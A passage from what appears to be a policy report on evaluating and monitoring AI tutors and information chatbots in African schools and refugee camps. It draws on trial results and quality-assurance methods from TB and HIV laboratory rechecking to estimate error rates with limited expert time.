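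### A test without the chatbot

Pupils did not notice the harm. Those with the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than the textbook group. Those with the restricted version thought they had done better, but they had not. A programme that relied on a satisfaction survey would have kept both versions.

Teachers' opinions are not a much more reliable measure of learning. In Sierra Leone, teachers from every school stressed how excited pupils were about Gemini, and one had seen children "rushing to attend classes". But if the estimate for grade 7 is right, some of these excited pupils learned slightly less than they would have from ordinary lessons. The number of problems completed is an even worse measure, because pupils can raise it by copying.

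A short test without the chatbot can reveal the problem, even with no expert in the room. A mathematics teacher writes ten questions and an answer key once. A facilitator collects the tablets, hands out paper, keeps the pupils from talking and marks their answers against the key. A facilitator who cannot add fractions can still see that a pupil wrote 2/5 where the key has 5/6. Each pupil has to work alone, because in a pair one child can do all the thinking.

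The same test detects both copying and wrong teaching, because a pupil who learned a wrong method also gets the question wrong. It cannot distinguish the two, but a teacher could do so by reading the chats about the questions that many pupils failed, which takes far less time than reading every chat.

Scores are hard to interpret without a comparison group. The 27% average in the Turkish exam would have looked like the result of a hard exam if nobody had known that the textbook group scored 32%. A programme could use the chatbot to teach a topic in half of its classes, then swap the two halves for the next topic so that no class goes without the chatbot for long.

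It would need a good many pupils. Exam scores in Turkey had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, and the loss was 5.4 points. The approximation used for the Penda trial, with the variance of the scores in place of p(1 − p), gives the number of pupils needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a loss:

7.85 × (27.7² + 27.7²) ÷ 5.4² ≈ 413

That is about 14 classes of 30 in each group, and more are needed because pupils in the same class resemble one another. Swapping the groups and adjusting for earlier grades would reduce the number. A single school could detect only a much larger loss, but a ministry or aid agency with dozens of classrooms could detect one this size within a term.

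The Edo and Sierra Leone trials both ended with tests that pupils took without the chatbot, which is the main reason to believe that the pupils learned something and didn't just produce good work with help. Neither team has reported whether the gains lasted. A second test a few months later would show whether they did, and would take another hour of class time.

### Rori, a cheaper tutor on WhatsApp

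Rori, a mathematics tutor made by the West African school network Rising Academies, works on inexpensive phones and slow connections. It gives the pupil a short lesson and then practice questions. According to Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation*, Rori costs about $5 per pupil and responds to a wrong answer by offering a hint, then pointing out a likely misconception, and only then going through the full solution. The restricted chatbot in Turkey gave help in a similar order. Where the developers have written the lessons and hints in advance, a mathematics teacher can check each one before any child sees it, as doctors checked the rules in the childhood-illness tablets.

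*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson et al., 2024) tested Rori with about 1,000 pupils in 11 Ghanaian schools. For eight months, pupils in some of the schools used it for two half-hour sessions a week on top of their normal lessons, and they gained 0.37 SD more than pupils in the other schools. As in Edo State, the control group had no extra time. The researchers also assigned whole schools to use Rori or not, so one or two unusually good schools could account for much of the difference.

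These were Rising Academies' own schools, where staff had reason to make the program work. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* outlines a study of 24 other Ghanaian schools, some private and some government-run, and J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a full-scale trial to follow it. Their results will be a better guide to what a ministry could expect. Anthropic reports that Rising Academies now builds Rori with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and has reached more than 150,000 pupils. If Claude writes more of the teaching afresh for each pupil, a check of prepared lessons will cover less of what pupils are taught.

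### When a pupil discloses abuse

A child alone with a chatbot may tell it something she has told no adult. A test will never reveal this, and the child needs help from a person quickly. Rori is the only one of the four tutors with a published procedure for handling such messages. Levonian and Henkel (2024) describe it in *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*. They designed it for a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, held before the mathematics lessons, that encouraged pupils to believe practice would make them better at the subject.

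Software checks every message from the pupil or the model against a list of swear words. A program then scores the message from 0 to 1 for categories such as harassment, sexual content and self-harm, and what happens next depends on the category.

- **Low risk**, such as an insult: Rori asks the pupil to continue with a more appropriate message.
- **High risk**, meaning self-harm, threats or sexual content involving children: Rori ends the conversation and tells the pupil that a real person needs to look at it and may get in touch. An email alerts the staff, who have a basic protocol for reporting disclosures such as sexual abuse or suicidal thoughts.

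Between February and May 2024, 8,168 pupils used the conversation outside school. The software flagged 27 conversations, one of them as high risk. Staff investigated and found violent language but no sign of self-harm. Levonian and Henkel also examined 48 conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag. In 40 of them, a pupil wrote something that called for caution or correction, and in three of those the model ignored it or gave an evasive reply. They judged none of the model's messages objectionable in themselves.

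The staff handled no confirmed disclosure, so the protocol remains untested in practice. Perhaps no pupil made one, since the conversation was short and about mathematics, but the software may also have missed some. A child could write "I don't want to go home when my uncle is there" without using any word that a filter would obviously flag. Levonian and Henkel read 100 random conversations and found no missed messages, but those conversations came from an earlier trial in classrooms, where pupils had less privacy. Finding none in a sample of 100 also cannot rule out a rate of up to 3%. They report no random check of low-scoring conversations for the pupils at home.

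A school counsellor or a trained member of staff could read a few hundred of these messages a month. They would not need to be a mathematics teacher, and they would be better than most mathematics experts at recognising a frightened child. They should know the pupils' languages, because a filter built mainly for English may do worse with Krio or with English spelled by ear.

Ending the conversation also has drawbacks. Levonian and Henkel defend leaving the reply to a person, but call the abrupt ending "not ideal" and suggest connecting the pupil to live support or to someone at school. Rori stays silent until staff respond, and they do not report how long that takes. In the meantime, the pupil may conclude that speaking up was a mistake. If she is using a family phone, the person she is afraid of may also read the message.

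Neither the Nigerian nor the Sierra Leonean researchers describe a procedure for responding when a pupil discloses a personal problem. The pupils shared a screen with a classmate, which makes such disclosures less likely. In Sierra Leone, software removed personal details from the transcripts before the researchers analysed them. This protects pupils' privacy, but a researcher who found a plea for help could not have told from the transcript which child wrote it.

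## Tablets and chatbots for learning in refugee camps

Aid agencies have mostly given children in refugee camps tablets with fixed lessons, rather than chatbots like those in Edo State and Port Loko. The agencies' chatbots are mainly for teachers or for adults who need information. Researchers have tested the tablets in randomized trials but have published much less about the chatbots.

### Fixed lessons in Dzaleka and Nyarugusu

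The British nonprofit onebillion makes an app called onecourse that teaches basic reading, writing and arithmetic. An animated teacher explains and demonstrates, and the child works through thousands of activities, games and stories in a planned order. Newer versions use a short test to start each child at a suitable level. The app works offline, on tablets that charge from solar-powered batteries.

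Because the lessons are fixed, experts can check them in advance, as they can with Rori's prepared lessons. If a course had 4,000 activities and a teacher spent two minutes on each, the check would take about 133 hours per language and stay valid until onebillion changed the course. A facilitator who is weak in mathematics can then run the lessons without having to judge them.

Imagine Worldwide, a nonprofit that runs tablet programmes with this app, tested it at one school in the Dzaleka camp in Malawi and one in the Nyarugusu camp in Tanzania. At each school, it randomly chose which children used the tablets and which did not. It reported the results in its *Summary of Research on onebillion's Learning Software* (2023).

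| | Dzaleka, 2020 | Nyarugusu, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 317, from preschool to grade 3 | 300, in grades 1–3 |
| Length | 5 months, during the school day | 8 weeks, during the school break |
| Planned tablet time | 20 minutes a day, maths only | 40 minutes a day, reading and maths |
| Language | English | Kiswahili |
| Actual time per subject | 19 hours | 8 hours |
| Children who attended at least half the time | 70% | 67% |
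| Effect on literacy | – | 0.20 SD |
| Effect on maths | 0.02 SD | 0.44 SD |

Imagine Worldwide also reports a gain of 0.36 SD in "early math" for Dzaleka. That figure covers only number sense, because the version of the app used there taught little else. On the full maths test, children with tablets did no better than the others. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Technology Improve Education in Refugee Camps and Host Communities?* mentions a second Dzaleka trial that improved literacy, but gives no effect size.

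The Nyarugusu result is stronger, at least in maths. The literacy gain misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although *Using EdTech to Avoid Learning Loss Between School Years* (Levesque, Chigeda and colleagues, 2024) counts it as significant. The trial compares tablet lessons with a school holiday, which the children without tablets spent on whatever was available, such as private tuition, educational television, religious lessons or the playground. Imagine Worldwide equates the maths gain with 19 extra weeks of learning, but it calculates this from how much the other children learned during the break, so it does not mean 19 weeks of school.

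The Nyarugusu sessions got more attention than most ordinary programmes would. Facilitators supervised them, and staff of the International Rescue Committee (IRC), the aid agency that runs the camp's schools, visited every week. Researchers observed lessons every two weeks.

Children who attended more probably learned more, but the trials are weaker evidence for this than they look. Imagine Worldwide estimates a maths effect of 0.65 SD for the Nyarugusu children who attended at least half the time. That is almost exactly the overall effect divided by the share who attended that often (0.44 ÷ 0.67 = 0.66). The calculation assumes that children who attended less often gained nothing. If they gained something, the effect on regular attenders was smaller.

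A correct lesson can also fail to teach a child. *onecourse evidence synthesis* (Pitchford and Levesque, 2024) reports that after a 13-month trial in Malawian government schools, about 40% of the children with tablets could not read a single word of a sentence, compared with about 60% of those who had only ordinary teaching. Checking the content in advance would not reveal this failure, but a facilitator who can read could detect it by asking each child to read a sentence aloud. Malawi is now introducing the app used in the trial in all of its roughly 6,000 state primary schools. *110 Learning Tablets Boost Digital Education at Fountain of Hope Malawi* (2026) reports that a local organisation in Dzaleka has received another 110 tablets.

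### Can't Wait to Learn

War Child, an aid organisation for children affected by conflict, runs a similar program called Can't Wait to Learn. Education ministries approve its content, and pupils must master each step before moving on. The table combines results from Turan, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Education Innovations*.

| Country and pupils | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
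| Sudan: 221 children aged 7–9, new to school | Other children, not randomized | 0.90 SD in literacy and in numeracy |
| Lebanon: 390 out-of-school children aged 10–14 | None | 0.3 SD in numeracy |
| Chad: 822 pupils in refugee and host communities | Other schools, not randomized | 0.8 SD for girls, 0.2 SD for boys |
| Uganda: 1,507 pupils in 30 government schools | Randomized by school | 0.32 SD in literacy, 0.25 SD in numeracy |

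The Ugandan trial is the most reliable, but it did not cover camp schools. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Can't Wait to Learn* (2024) reports that the researchers excluded seven schools because they were in refugee settlements. The Chadian study is closer to camp conditions but has a weaker design.

In Uganda, War Child's project officers observed 108 sessions, or 11% of the total, and completed a 19-item form on matters such as tablet handling, session length and the teacher's behaviour. The schools scored 91% on average. The form helped officers decide which teachers to coach and on what, but it did not measure learning. Tests of learning showed that pupils who used the tablets made less progress in writing than the others, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations depending on the analysis. Perhaps they had less practice with a pencil, since the program took up 40% of their lesson time.

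Lessons from human teachers can also fail to improve learning. In Kenya's Kakuma camp, girls in grades 7 and 8 received extra classes at weekends and during holidays, but American Institutes for Research's *Education in Humanitarian Contexts* reports that these did not improve learning. Many girls attended irregularly, and teachers lacked suitable materials. But the girls had described smaller classes and kinder teachers, and the programme had coaches who were supposed to observe lessons and advise the teachers, so without a test and a comparison group it might well have seemed successful.

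### aprendIA, a chatbot for teachers

The International Rescue Committee's (IRC's) aprendIA chatbot gives teachers in crisis areas short courses and answers their questions over WhatsApp. It combines OpenAI's ChatGPT with the IRC's own training material. The IRC says that in north-eastern Nigeria, where the chatbot works in English and Hausa, about 5,800 teachers use it and more than 22,000 should have access in 2026.

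Teachers ask mostly about managing a class, and they can judge much of that advice themselves. If aprendIA suggests a way to quieten 100 children, the teacher can try it the next morning and see whether it works. She is less able to judge an explanation of subtraction if she has never understood it well, and she would then teach any mistake in it to all 100 children.

The IRC says its specialists review responses for quality, accuracy and safety, but it does not say how many they read or how many were wrong. The specialists can hardly read every response. In 2025 research, a third of teachers used aprendIA weekly, and half of those used it three or four times a week. If that holds for 5,800 teachers, they start about 4,350 sessions a week. Assuming ten answers a session and one minute to check each, reviewing every answer would take 18 people working full time, and about four times as many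 once 22,000 teachers have joined.

The other published results concern use and satisfaction. In early testing, 78% of teachers found the chatbot easy to use and thought it would help them manage their classes, according to *aprendIA*, a page by Airbel Impact Lab, the IRC's research arm. An independent evaluation of teaching and learning will start only in 2027, after most of the planned expansion in 2026.

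Airbel also wants to deploy aprendIA quickly in new emergencies. It designed and launched a version for early childhood education in Bangladesh in under four weeks, and hopes to cut this to under two. Reusing tested courses makes this speed reasonable for the course material. But the translations and the chatbot's free-form answers in a new language still need checking, and two weeks is a short time to find and brief people who know both the language and the subject.

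### Signpost and its library of answers

Signpost, also run by the IRC, gives displaced people information on topics like documents, shelter and legal help. It has reached more than 20 million people since 2015, and its 2024 AI pilots worked in 11 languages, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024).

Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* follows a question from a man in Baghdad who wants a passport.

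1. The software identifies what he wants and searches a library of almost 30,000 articles written by Signpost, along with lists of local services.
2. It sends the relevant passages to a language model together with his question and 166 rules. One rule tells the model to answer only from the library and otherwise to explain that it does not know.
3. A second program checks the draft against 58 more rules, such as a ban on invented sources, and rewrites it if it breaks one.
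4. The man receives the answer with its sources.

Restricting the model to the library prevents many made-up answers, but the answers are then only as accurate as the articles. If the passport office has moved, the chatbot may give the old address and cite a real article for it. At ten minutes an article, checking 30,000 articles once would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. The Associated Press (2024) reports that local organisations help Signpost vet the information.

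In early pilots, the AI's responses met Signpost's quality standards about 75% of the time, according to the International Rescue Committee. Staff therefore had to review each response before sending it, but they still became nearly 70% more productive. At those rates, a worker who used to answer 100 questions a day could answer 170, and about 42 of the drafts would need fixing. If she overlooked one faulty draft in ten, about four people a day would receive a bad answer.

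The 25% may not be a rate of factual error. Signpost says a good answer should be sensitive to trauma, tailored to the person, safe, and honest about what the service can do. It considered making accuracy a separate criterion but decided that these four partly covered it. An answer could be kind, clear and modest and still give the wrong closing date for registration.

Expert review changed the system. Signpost's protection officers, who specialise in keeping clients safe, noticed that the chatbot was ordering people to take particular actions, so Signpost added this problem to the fourth criterion to track it. After the pilots, the IRC also built a new platform for chatbots that are meant to recognise their limits and answer people directly only once they have proved reliable. It has tried these chatbots in eight countries, and in some of them they deal directly with the public. The IRC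 has not published a new figure to compare with the 75%, or named any chatbot that it had to stop.

Automatic checks like Signpost's 58 rules may work less well outside English. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, which builds on work by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani at Mozilla, tested three other checking programs on answers to 30 asylum questions, each in English and Farsi. The researchers compared the programs' scores with those of one person fluent in Farsi. On a five-point scale, a program called FlowJudge scored one model's English answers 0.4 points higher than that person did, and its Farsi answers 1.2 points higher. When the researchers gave another program, Glider, the same rules in Farsi instead of English, its score changed by two points or more for 36% to 53% of answers, depending on the model that wrote them.

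The programs also approved answers containing facts they could not check. When asked how long an Iranian in Milan had to appeal a rejected asylum claim, the models gave inconsistent deadlines of around 15 or 30 days. FlowJudge rated such answers as fully compliant, though it had no way to look up the law. Other dangers depend on who is asking. Advice to contact one's embassy is sensible for a tourist but could expose a political refugee to arrest.

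### Teachers first, or children directly?

Brookings argues that AI in education emergencies should start with teachers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, technology for adults, such as training for teachers and tutoring by phone, showed promise. Tools that children used directly had weaker and more variable results, especially for young children. Brookings acknowledges that these tools did not use AI and that the findings may not apply to people fleeing a war.

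Oversight is also a good reason to have chatbots advise teachers rather than teach children directly. A teacher can reject a bad suggestion before it reaches a child, and she may notice when a lesson fails. But she can protect pupils this way only in subjects she knows. The Nyarugusu and Ugandan trials also suggest that children can learn directly from software if the content is fixed and an adult keeps the sessions going.

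In some places, pupils have no teacher. Afghanistan, for example, bars girls from school after grade 6. *Safe and Effective AI for Learning* describes a tutoring chatbot that the company Lapis built for pupils there. It works over WhatsApp in Dari and Pashto, draws on about 15 million words of curriculum material, and requires a relevant reply from the pupil before moving to the next step. Testers tried to get it to discuss religion, politics and other subjects that could endanger pupils or staff. Pupils who need help can reach a person through the same channel.

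Without this chatbot, a girl who has no school may have only television lessons or nothing, so she would lose a good deal by waiting for qualified teachers. Whether she learns from it is less clear. Lapis monitors how often pupils return and how long they chat, and uses surveys and discussion groups, but describes no test of learning. Pupils may chat for a long time because they are interested or because they are confused.

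### How camp conditions weaken oversight

If a camp school tests its pupils in January and the weakest fifth leave by June, the average of those who remain will be about 0.35 SD above January's average even if nobody has learned anything. This difference is almost as large as the maths effect in Nyarugusu. Comparing each remaining child's two scores avoids this mistake but gives no information about the children who left.

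Finding learners who have left takes people and time. In the Ugandan trial, 106 of the 1,507 pupils moved away or changed school, and the researchers still tested 95% of the original group at the end. *Impact and Technical Evaluation* (2018), on learning games for Syrian refugee children, thanks field teams for "tireless efforts in tracking children and parents". A normal programme has no such team, so it may never detect the harm to those who leave, and it struggles to correct mistakes. If Signpost discovers that it gave someone the wrong asylum deadline, that person may already have crossed a border and changed phone numbers.

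Language differences can make errors harder to notice in the first place. Nyarugusu's schools teach both the Congolese and the Burundian curriculum, according to Airbel Impact Lab's *Pop-Up Class Tanzania*. In the tablet trial there, 92% of the children spoke at least some Kiswahili at home, but a facilitator could easily mistake a language problem among the other 8% for weak maths. In Dzaleka, the children learned maths in English, a second language for them. CODE (2026) lists weak English among the obstacles in Rwanda's refugee schools, along with poor access to computers and the internet. Expert reviewers also face a language barrier, since a mathematics teacher who reads only English cannot check an explanation in Hausa.

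Poor power and connections affect the two kinds of software differently. Offline tablets keep teaching when the network fails, but they can miss updates, as can the tablets used to treat sick children. Headquarters may also learn late how children are using them. In Nyarugusu, the researchers collected usage data once a term, which in an eight-week programme probably meant after the last lesson. Before then, only the weekly visits and daily attendance records could reveal a problem. A company can correct a chatbot for everyone at once, but if a school sends no messages, someone has to call or visit, as with a silent clinic.

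A bad system is hard to stop when the same organisation provides everything. In Nyarugusu, the IRC ran the schools, helped to evaluate the tablets and made the weekly visits. It may have done all of this well, but a parent with a complaint about the tablets would have had to take it to the agency that ran her child's school. Replacements are also scarce. According to Brookings, humanitarian agencies cut their 2025 funding request for education by 33% and the number of people they aimed to help by 43%. aprendIA depends on both WhatsApp and OpenAI, so either could interrupt it. Lapis has reduced one such risk by keeping a second language model in reserve.

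The most difficult conflict is over whether to keep records. Reviewers need the conversations to learn from errors, and they need to know whom to contact when correcting one. But a leaked conversation could reveal where a family is hiding, what a man told an asylum lawyer, or that an Afghan girl is still studying. Deleting the records protects these people but makes an audit impossible. Removing only the names, as in Sierra Leone, prevents reviewers from warning anyone, and a description of someone's journey may still identify them.

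### The gap in evidence on medical triage

Published evaluations of AI medical triage in refugee camps are hard to find. This gap is serious because the International Rescue Committee (2026) is already asking technology companies and philanthropists to fund AI tools that connect refugees to health care. The closest evidence comes from places such as the Somali clinics that used ALMANACH, a tool that followed fixed rules.

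People in crises may already be using general chatbots for triage outside any formal programme. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) is about volunteers in Emergency Response Rooms, local aid groups in Sudan, where 37% of health facilities are not functioning. A volunteer who asked a chatbot whether a wounded man could wait until morning would be using it for triage, and no nurse would see the question or the answer.

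Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for a study in a camp. PROMPTS depends on a nurse being able to phone the woman back and on a hospital she can reach. A refugee may share a phone with several families, speak a language the model handles badly, or need permission to leave the camp for treatment. Researchers would have to count both the urgent cases the system missed and the flagged patients who reached a doctor.

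## Monitoring designs for a small budget of expert hours

Laboratory networks faced a similar shortage of experts long before AI. In many poor countries, thousands of people with limited training test patients for tuberculosis and HIV in clinics that have no specialist, and the work is checked for errors by a few experts. They cannot repeat every test, so they estimate how often the testers are wrong by rechecking a random selection of tests or sending out specimens whose results they already know. AI programmes can copy both methods.

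### Rechecking tuberculosis slides

A technician tests for tuberculosis by smearing sputum on a glass slide, staining it and searching for bacteria under a microscope. *Decentralization of Acid Fast Bacilli(AFB) External Quality Assurance Using Blind Rechecking* (Melese, Jerene and colleagues, 2016) describes how two large regions of Ethiopia check this work.

1. Every quarter, a district health worker visits each clinic and draws a random sample of its stored slides.
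2. A technician at a nearby hospital reads them without knowing what the clinic reported.
3. A quality officer compares the two readings and passes only the disagreements to a senior reader. If the senior reader and the hospital technician also disagree, a third expert reads the slide, and two matching expert readings decide.
4. Hospital staff visit the clinics that made mistakes to find the cause, such as a faulty microscope. If a patient's result has changed, they tell the treating clinician.

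None of this works unless the clinic keeps its slides. Stop TB Partnership's standard procedure tells laboratories to keep every slide, whatever the result. In Addis Ababa, researchers could recheck only 14 of 33 laboratories because the other 19 did not store slides, according to *External quality assessment of AFB smear microscopy performances and its associated factors*. Experts likewise cannot recheck an AI programme's work if the programme has deleted its records.

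Ethiopia sets the number of slides to check by *lot quality assurance sampling*, a way of judging a whole batch, or lot, from a few items. Here the lot is one laboratory's slides for a year. The sample is large enough that it would very probably include at least one error if the laboratory missed a fifth of its positive slides, and no errors are acceptable.

Suppose a laboratory reads 2,000 slides and correctly reports 100 as positive. If those are only 80% of the true positives, it has missed 25, or one in 76 of the 1,900 slides it called negative. For a 95% chance that their sample includes at least one missed positive, the checkers need to read about three times 76 slides, or 228. Ethiopia's guidelines set the number at 216 for a laboratory of this size. The same calculation comes close to the official number for other laboratories with more than 1,000 negative slides a year.

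| Slides reported as positive | Missed positives among the negative slides | Three times that number | Ethiopia's yearly sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 in 156 | 468 | 456 |
| 5% | 1 in 76 | 228 | 216 |
| 10% | 1 in 36 | 108 | 104 |
| 15% | 1 in 23 | 68 | 69 |

A single error is a good reason to visit a laboratory, but not enough to prove that it is bad or to justify closing it. Even a laboratory that finds 95% of positives and reports 10% of its slides as positive would have nearly an even chance of an error in its yearly sample.

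By mid-2014, the two regions had expanded from 4 checking centres to 82, which had reread 248,832 slides in just over two years. In the clinics that joined first, false negatives fell from 7.6% to 1.6%, then rose to 5.2% in the next quarter. These percentages compare missed slides with positive ones, so 7.6% was about 70 missed slides among 12,894 that the clinics had called negative. Melese and colleagues attribute such swings to clinics new to the scheme and to newly assigned, less-trained staff. All the errors in that last quarter came from 48 of the 507 clinics, so supervisors knew which ones to visit.

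The hospital readers worked mostly in their spare time and received $2 or $5 per 20 slides, depending on the region. The district worker received $7.50 per clinic. At those rates, the scheme cost about 28 to 43 cents a slide, excluding training, equipment and routine supervision.

Uganda uses a simpler rule and rechecks 40 slides a year from each laboratory. *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program* (Nsawotebba, Ibanda and colleagues, 2023) reports that sensitivity rose from 89% to 95% in the 660 laboratories that took part from 2008 to 2017. *External Quality Assessment of Sputum Smear Microscopy in Tuberculosis Laboratories in Sughd* (Chang, Luelmo and colleagues, 2016) reports a rise from 88% to 97% in two years in northern Tajikistan. None of the three evaluations had a comparison group, and all three programmes also trained technicians, so rechecking probably accounts for only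 part of the improvement.

Rechecking is also slow. In Ethiopia, the hospitals take a month to read the slides and another two months to visit the clinics, so the findings mostly help later patients.

### Known samples for HIV testing sites

HIV programmes run too many tests to repeat a useful share of them, so reference laboratories send each site a *proficiency panel*, a few samples whose HIV status the laboratory already knows. The laboratories ship the samples as dried pellets that need no refrigeration. The site adds liquid, tests the samples as it would a patient's blood and reports the results.

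Zambia sent HIV testing sites five samples to test in 2009 and again in 2010. *Accuracy in HIV Rapid Testing among Laboratory and Non-laboratory Personnel in Zambia* (Mwangala, Musonda and colleagues, 2016) reports that average accuracy rose from 93.1% to 96.9%, with the largest gain among lay counsellors. The true figures were probably lower. Only 51% of sites replied in the first year and 72% in the second, and the most remote sites were the least likely to take part. Testers may also have taken extra care with the samples or given them to their most experienced colleague.

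In the second year, 27 of the 33 false negatives came from a single weakly positive sample. If Zambia had sent only clear-cut samples, it would have found only the other 6 and concluded that testers almost never missed an infection.

Panels are cheap, and Myanmar's scheme cost about $11,700 in 2012 for 350 laboratories, or $33 each, including training and visits to laboratories that did badly. *Ensuring accurate testing for human immunodeficiency virus in Myanmar* (Kyaw, Nozaki and colleagues, 2014) reports that only the visits revealed why results were wrong. Technicians were often reading the test too early, before a weak positive could appear. In an AI programme, a failed test case can likewise show that something is wrong, but somebody has to look at the software or the clinic to find out what.

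### How checking schemes decay

Ghana's HIV panels started with 205 sites in 2015 and reached 635 in 2018. A site needed 95 points out of 100 to pass, with 15 for each of six samples and 10 for paperwork, so one wrong result was enough to fail. *Improving the quality of HIV rapid testing in Ghana* (Nkrumah, Iriemenam and colleagues, 2022) reports that the pass rate rose from 27% in the first round to about 90% in the fifth, then fell to about 80% by the seventh. The exact figures differ between the paper's tables, but all of them show a peak in round five and a lower rate afterwards. In one table, the Western Region's rate fell from 81% to 45% in a single round, a much larger drop than the national average.

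The best round followed a series of supervisory visits. If a scheme sends out panels without such visits, bad results may not lead to any changes. In one Tanzanian district, only 4 of the 11 testing points that received panels took corrective action after an unsatisfactory result (*Testers' compliance to the quality standards of HIV rapid testing services*).

Funding for expert checks can also run out. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM) collected self-assessments from 18 countries in September 2025. Donors supplied more than 90% of the estimated budget for quality control and assurance, and countries expected cuts averaging 40% in this and similarly exposed areas, according to ASLM's *Building resilient diagnostics systems in a constrained fiscal environment*. A programme that relies on a donor to fund checks on its AI system should decide before launch what it will do if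 the checks stop while the system keeps running.

### How many cases to read

The factor of three in the slide calculation also gives an upper bound on the error rate when a reviewer finds no errors. If a system errs in a share p of cases, the chance of finding no error in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So a reviewer who reads n random cases and finds no error can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. At three minutes a case, getting that bound down to 1% takes about 300 cases, or 15 hours.

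| Random cases read, no error found | True error rate probably below | Expert hours | Time at ten hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1.5 | less than a week |
| 300 | 1% | 15 | a week and a half |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 | 15 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 | nearly 3 years |

A small programme can therefore rule out common errors but not rare ones. It might spend 15 weeks showing that the error rate is below 0.1%, and that result might no longer apply if the developer replaced the model in week 16.

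The limit rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n if the reviewer finds one error, and to about 6.3 ÷ n if the reviewer finds two. So one error in 300 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If she recognises only half, 300 clean cases support "under 2%" instead of "under 1%".

Even when the true error rate among messages treated as routine is below 1%, the system can miss a large share of urgent messages. In the invented clinic with 1,000 messages, the system treated 934 as routine. If nine of those (just under 1%) were urgent and the system caught 16 other urgent messages, its sensitivity would be only 64%. A programme that reports the error rate among routine messages should also estimate the share of all urgent messages that the system missed.

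### Which cases to read

A purely random sample contains few cases from small groups. Suppose a service handles 6,000 messages a week, 600 of them in a minority language. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 minority-language messages, too few to tell a good system from a mediocre one. Experts can instead read 200 messages in the main language and 100 in the minority language, chosen at random within each.

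It then has to correct for the uneven sampling, known as *reweighting*. If reviewers find 2 errors in the 200 and 5 in the 100, the raw rate is 7 in 300, or 2.3%. But the error rates are 1% and 5%, and the main language has nine times as many messages. The service's overall rate is

(5,400 × 1% + 600 × 5%) ÷ 6,000 = 1.4%.

Uganda's laboratories do much the same. They apply the error rates found in rechecked slides to the numbers of positive and negative slides in routine work. Programmes can use this method for any group in which errors are more likely or more harmful, such as newborns. Tuberculosis programmes can use it when they test people below the X-ray threshold.

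Reviewers who read only the cases where the system is uncertain would find more errors per hour, but they would miss the errors it makes confidently. If a model has no information about a drug's risks in pregnancy, for example, it may confidently recommend that drug to a pregnant patient.

Suppose a system treats 5,000 messages as routine, but 40 of them are urgent. It is uncertain about 500 of the 5,000, including 25 of the urgent ones. Reviewers who read those 500 can help 25 women. The other 15 urgent messages are among the 4,500 that nobody reads, and the reviewers couldn't tell if there were 150 instead. A programme needs to spend some hours on uncertain cases, to correct errors, and some on randomly chosen ones, to estimate how many errors remain.

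### Nurses first, physicians for disagreements

Ethiopia's rule that senior readers see only disagreements could also save physicians' time. A nurse reads the patient's message or notes without seeing the AI's answer and records a judgment. Software compares that judgment with the AI's answer, and a physician reads only the cases where they differ. The evidence for this arrangement comes from laboratories, so we can only infer its value for AI advice.

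Suppose the AI makes 1,000 routine decisions and gets 20 wrong. The nurse recognises 14 of these errors and also objects to 80 correct decisions. The physician then reads 94 cases, which takes under five hours, instead of the 50 hours needed to read all 1,000. However, the physician never sees the other six errors, because the nurse agrees with the AI on them.

The physician should therefore also read some cases on which the nurse and the AI agreed. In this example, both are wrong in about one in 150 of those cases, so reading 100 would give the physician a roughly even chance of finding an error.

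Hiding the AI's answer from the expert who checks it matters a great deal. WHO reports figures from two states that changed how they rechecked tuberculosis slides. In 1998, checkers could see the original results and the slides were not a random sample, and they estimated the laboratories' sensitivity at about 99%. In 2002, with random slides and hidden results, the estimates were 87% and 85%. It seems unlikely that the laboratories became so much worse in four years. A nurse who sees the AI's "routine" label before reading a message may agree with it just as readily as the checkers did with the results they could see.

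The first reviewers need testing as well. In *Performance evaluation of tuberculosis smear microscopists working at rechecking laboratories in Ethiopia*, Asrat, Kebede and colleagues (2017) gave ten slides with known results to each of 389 people at laboratories that recheck others' work. About 17% failed. The 389 together missed 29% of the positive slides that had very few bacteria and 6% of the other positive slides. Experience and previous training made no clear difference.

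Training in quality assurance itself may matter more. *Application of lot sampling of sputum AFB smears* reports that local supervisors without this training made 70 errors on 1,547 slides, while reference-laboratory technicians with it made 2 on 726. The two groups read slides from different clinics, so the comparison is rough. A programme could mix a few cases with known answers into each nurse's weekly pile and see how many she gets right.

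### Test cases after every change of model

Seeded test cases have known right answers and check software the way panels check HIV testers. The programme runs them before launch and again before it accepts a new model version or new instructions. Human testers can have their best colleague take the panel for them. That can't happen with software, but its developers can tune it to cases they have seen, so the programme should keep the set private.

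The set should include many difficult cases, like Zambia's weakly positive sample. For a service that sorts messages, these might be short replies, local slang and dangerous symptoms that a woman mentions in passing.

Running the old and new versions on the same cases leaves the physician little work. Suppose the old version flags 90 of 100 urgent messages and the new one flags 80, with 14 flagged only by the old version and 4 only by the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The physician can read all 18 messages in under an hour and see what kind the new version misses. This works best for decisions such as "urgent" or "routine". Free-text answers are worded differently each time, so someone has to compare them against written criteria, perhaps with the help of an AI grader that physicians have checked.

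Staff can also test a whole message service. For example, a staff member can text from an ordinary phone that her baby has not moved since morning, and time how long it takes a nurse to call. She should say that it was a test as soon as the nurse calls, to take as little time as possible from real patients.

### Telephone calls and complaints

Phone calls to patients, like those on days 3 and 14 of the Penda trial, can reveal harm that the records do not show. It helps to ask whether the patient has since been to another clinic or hospital.

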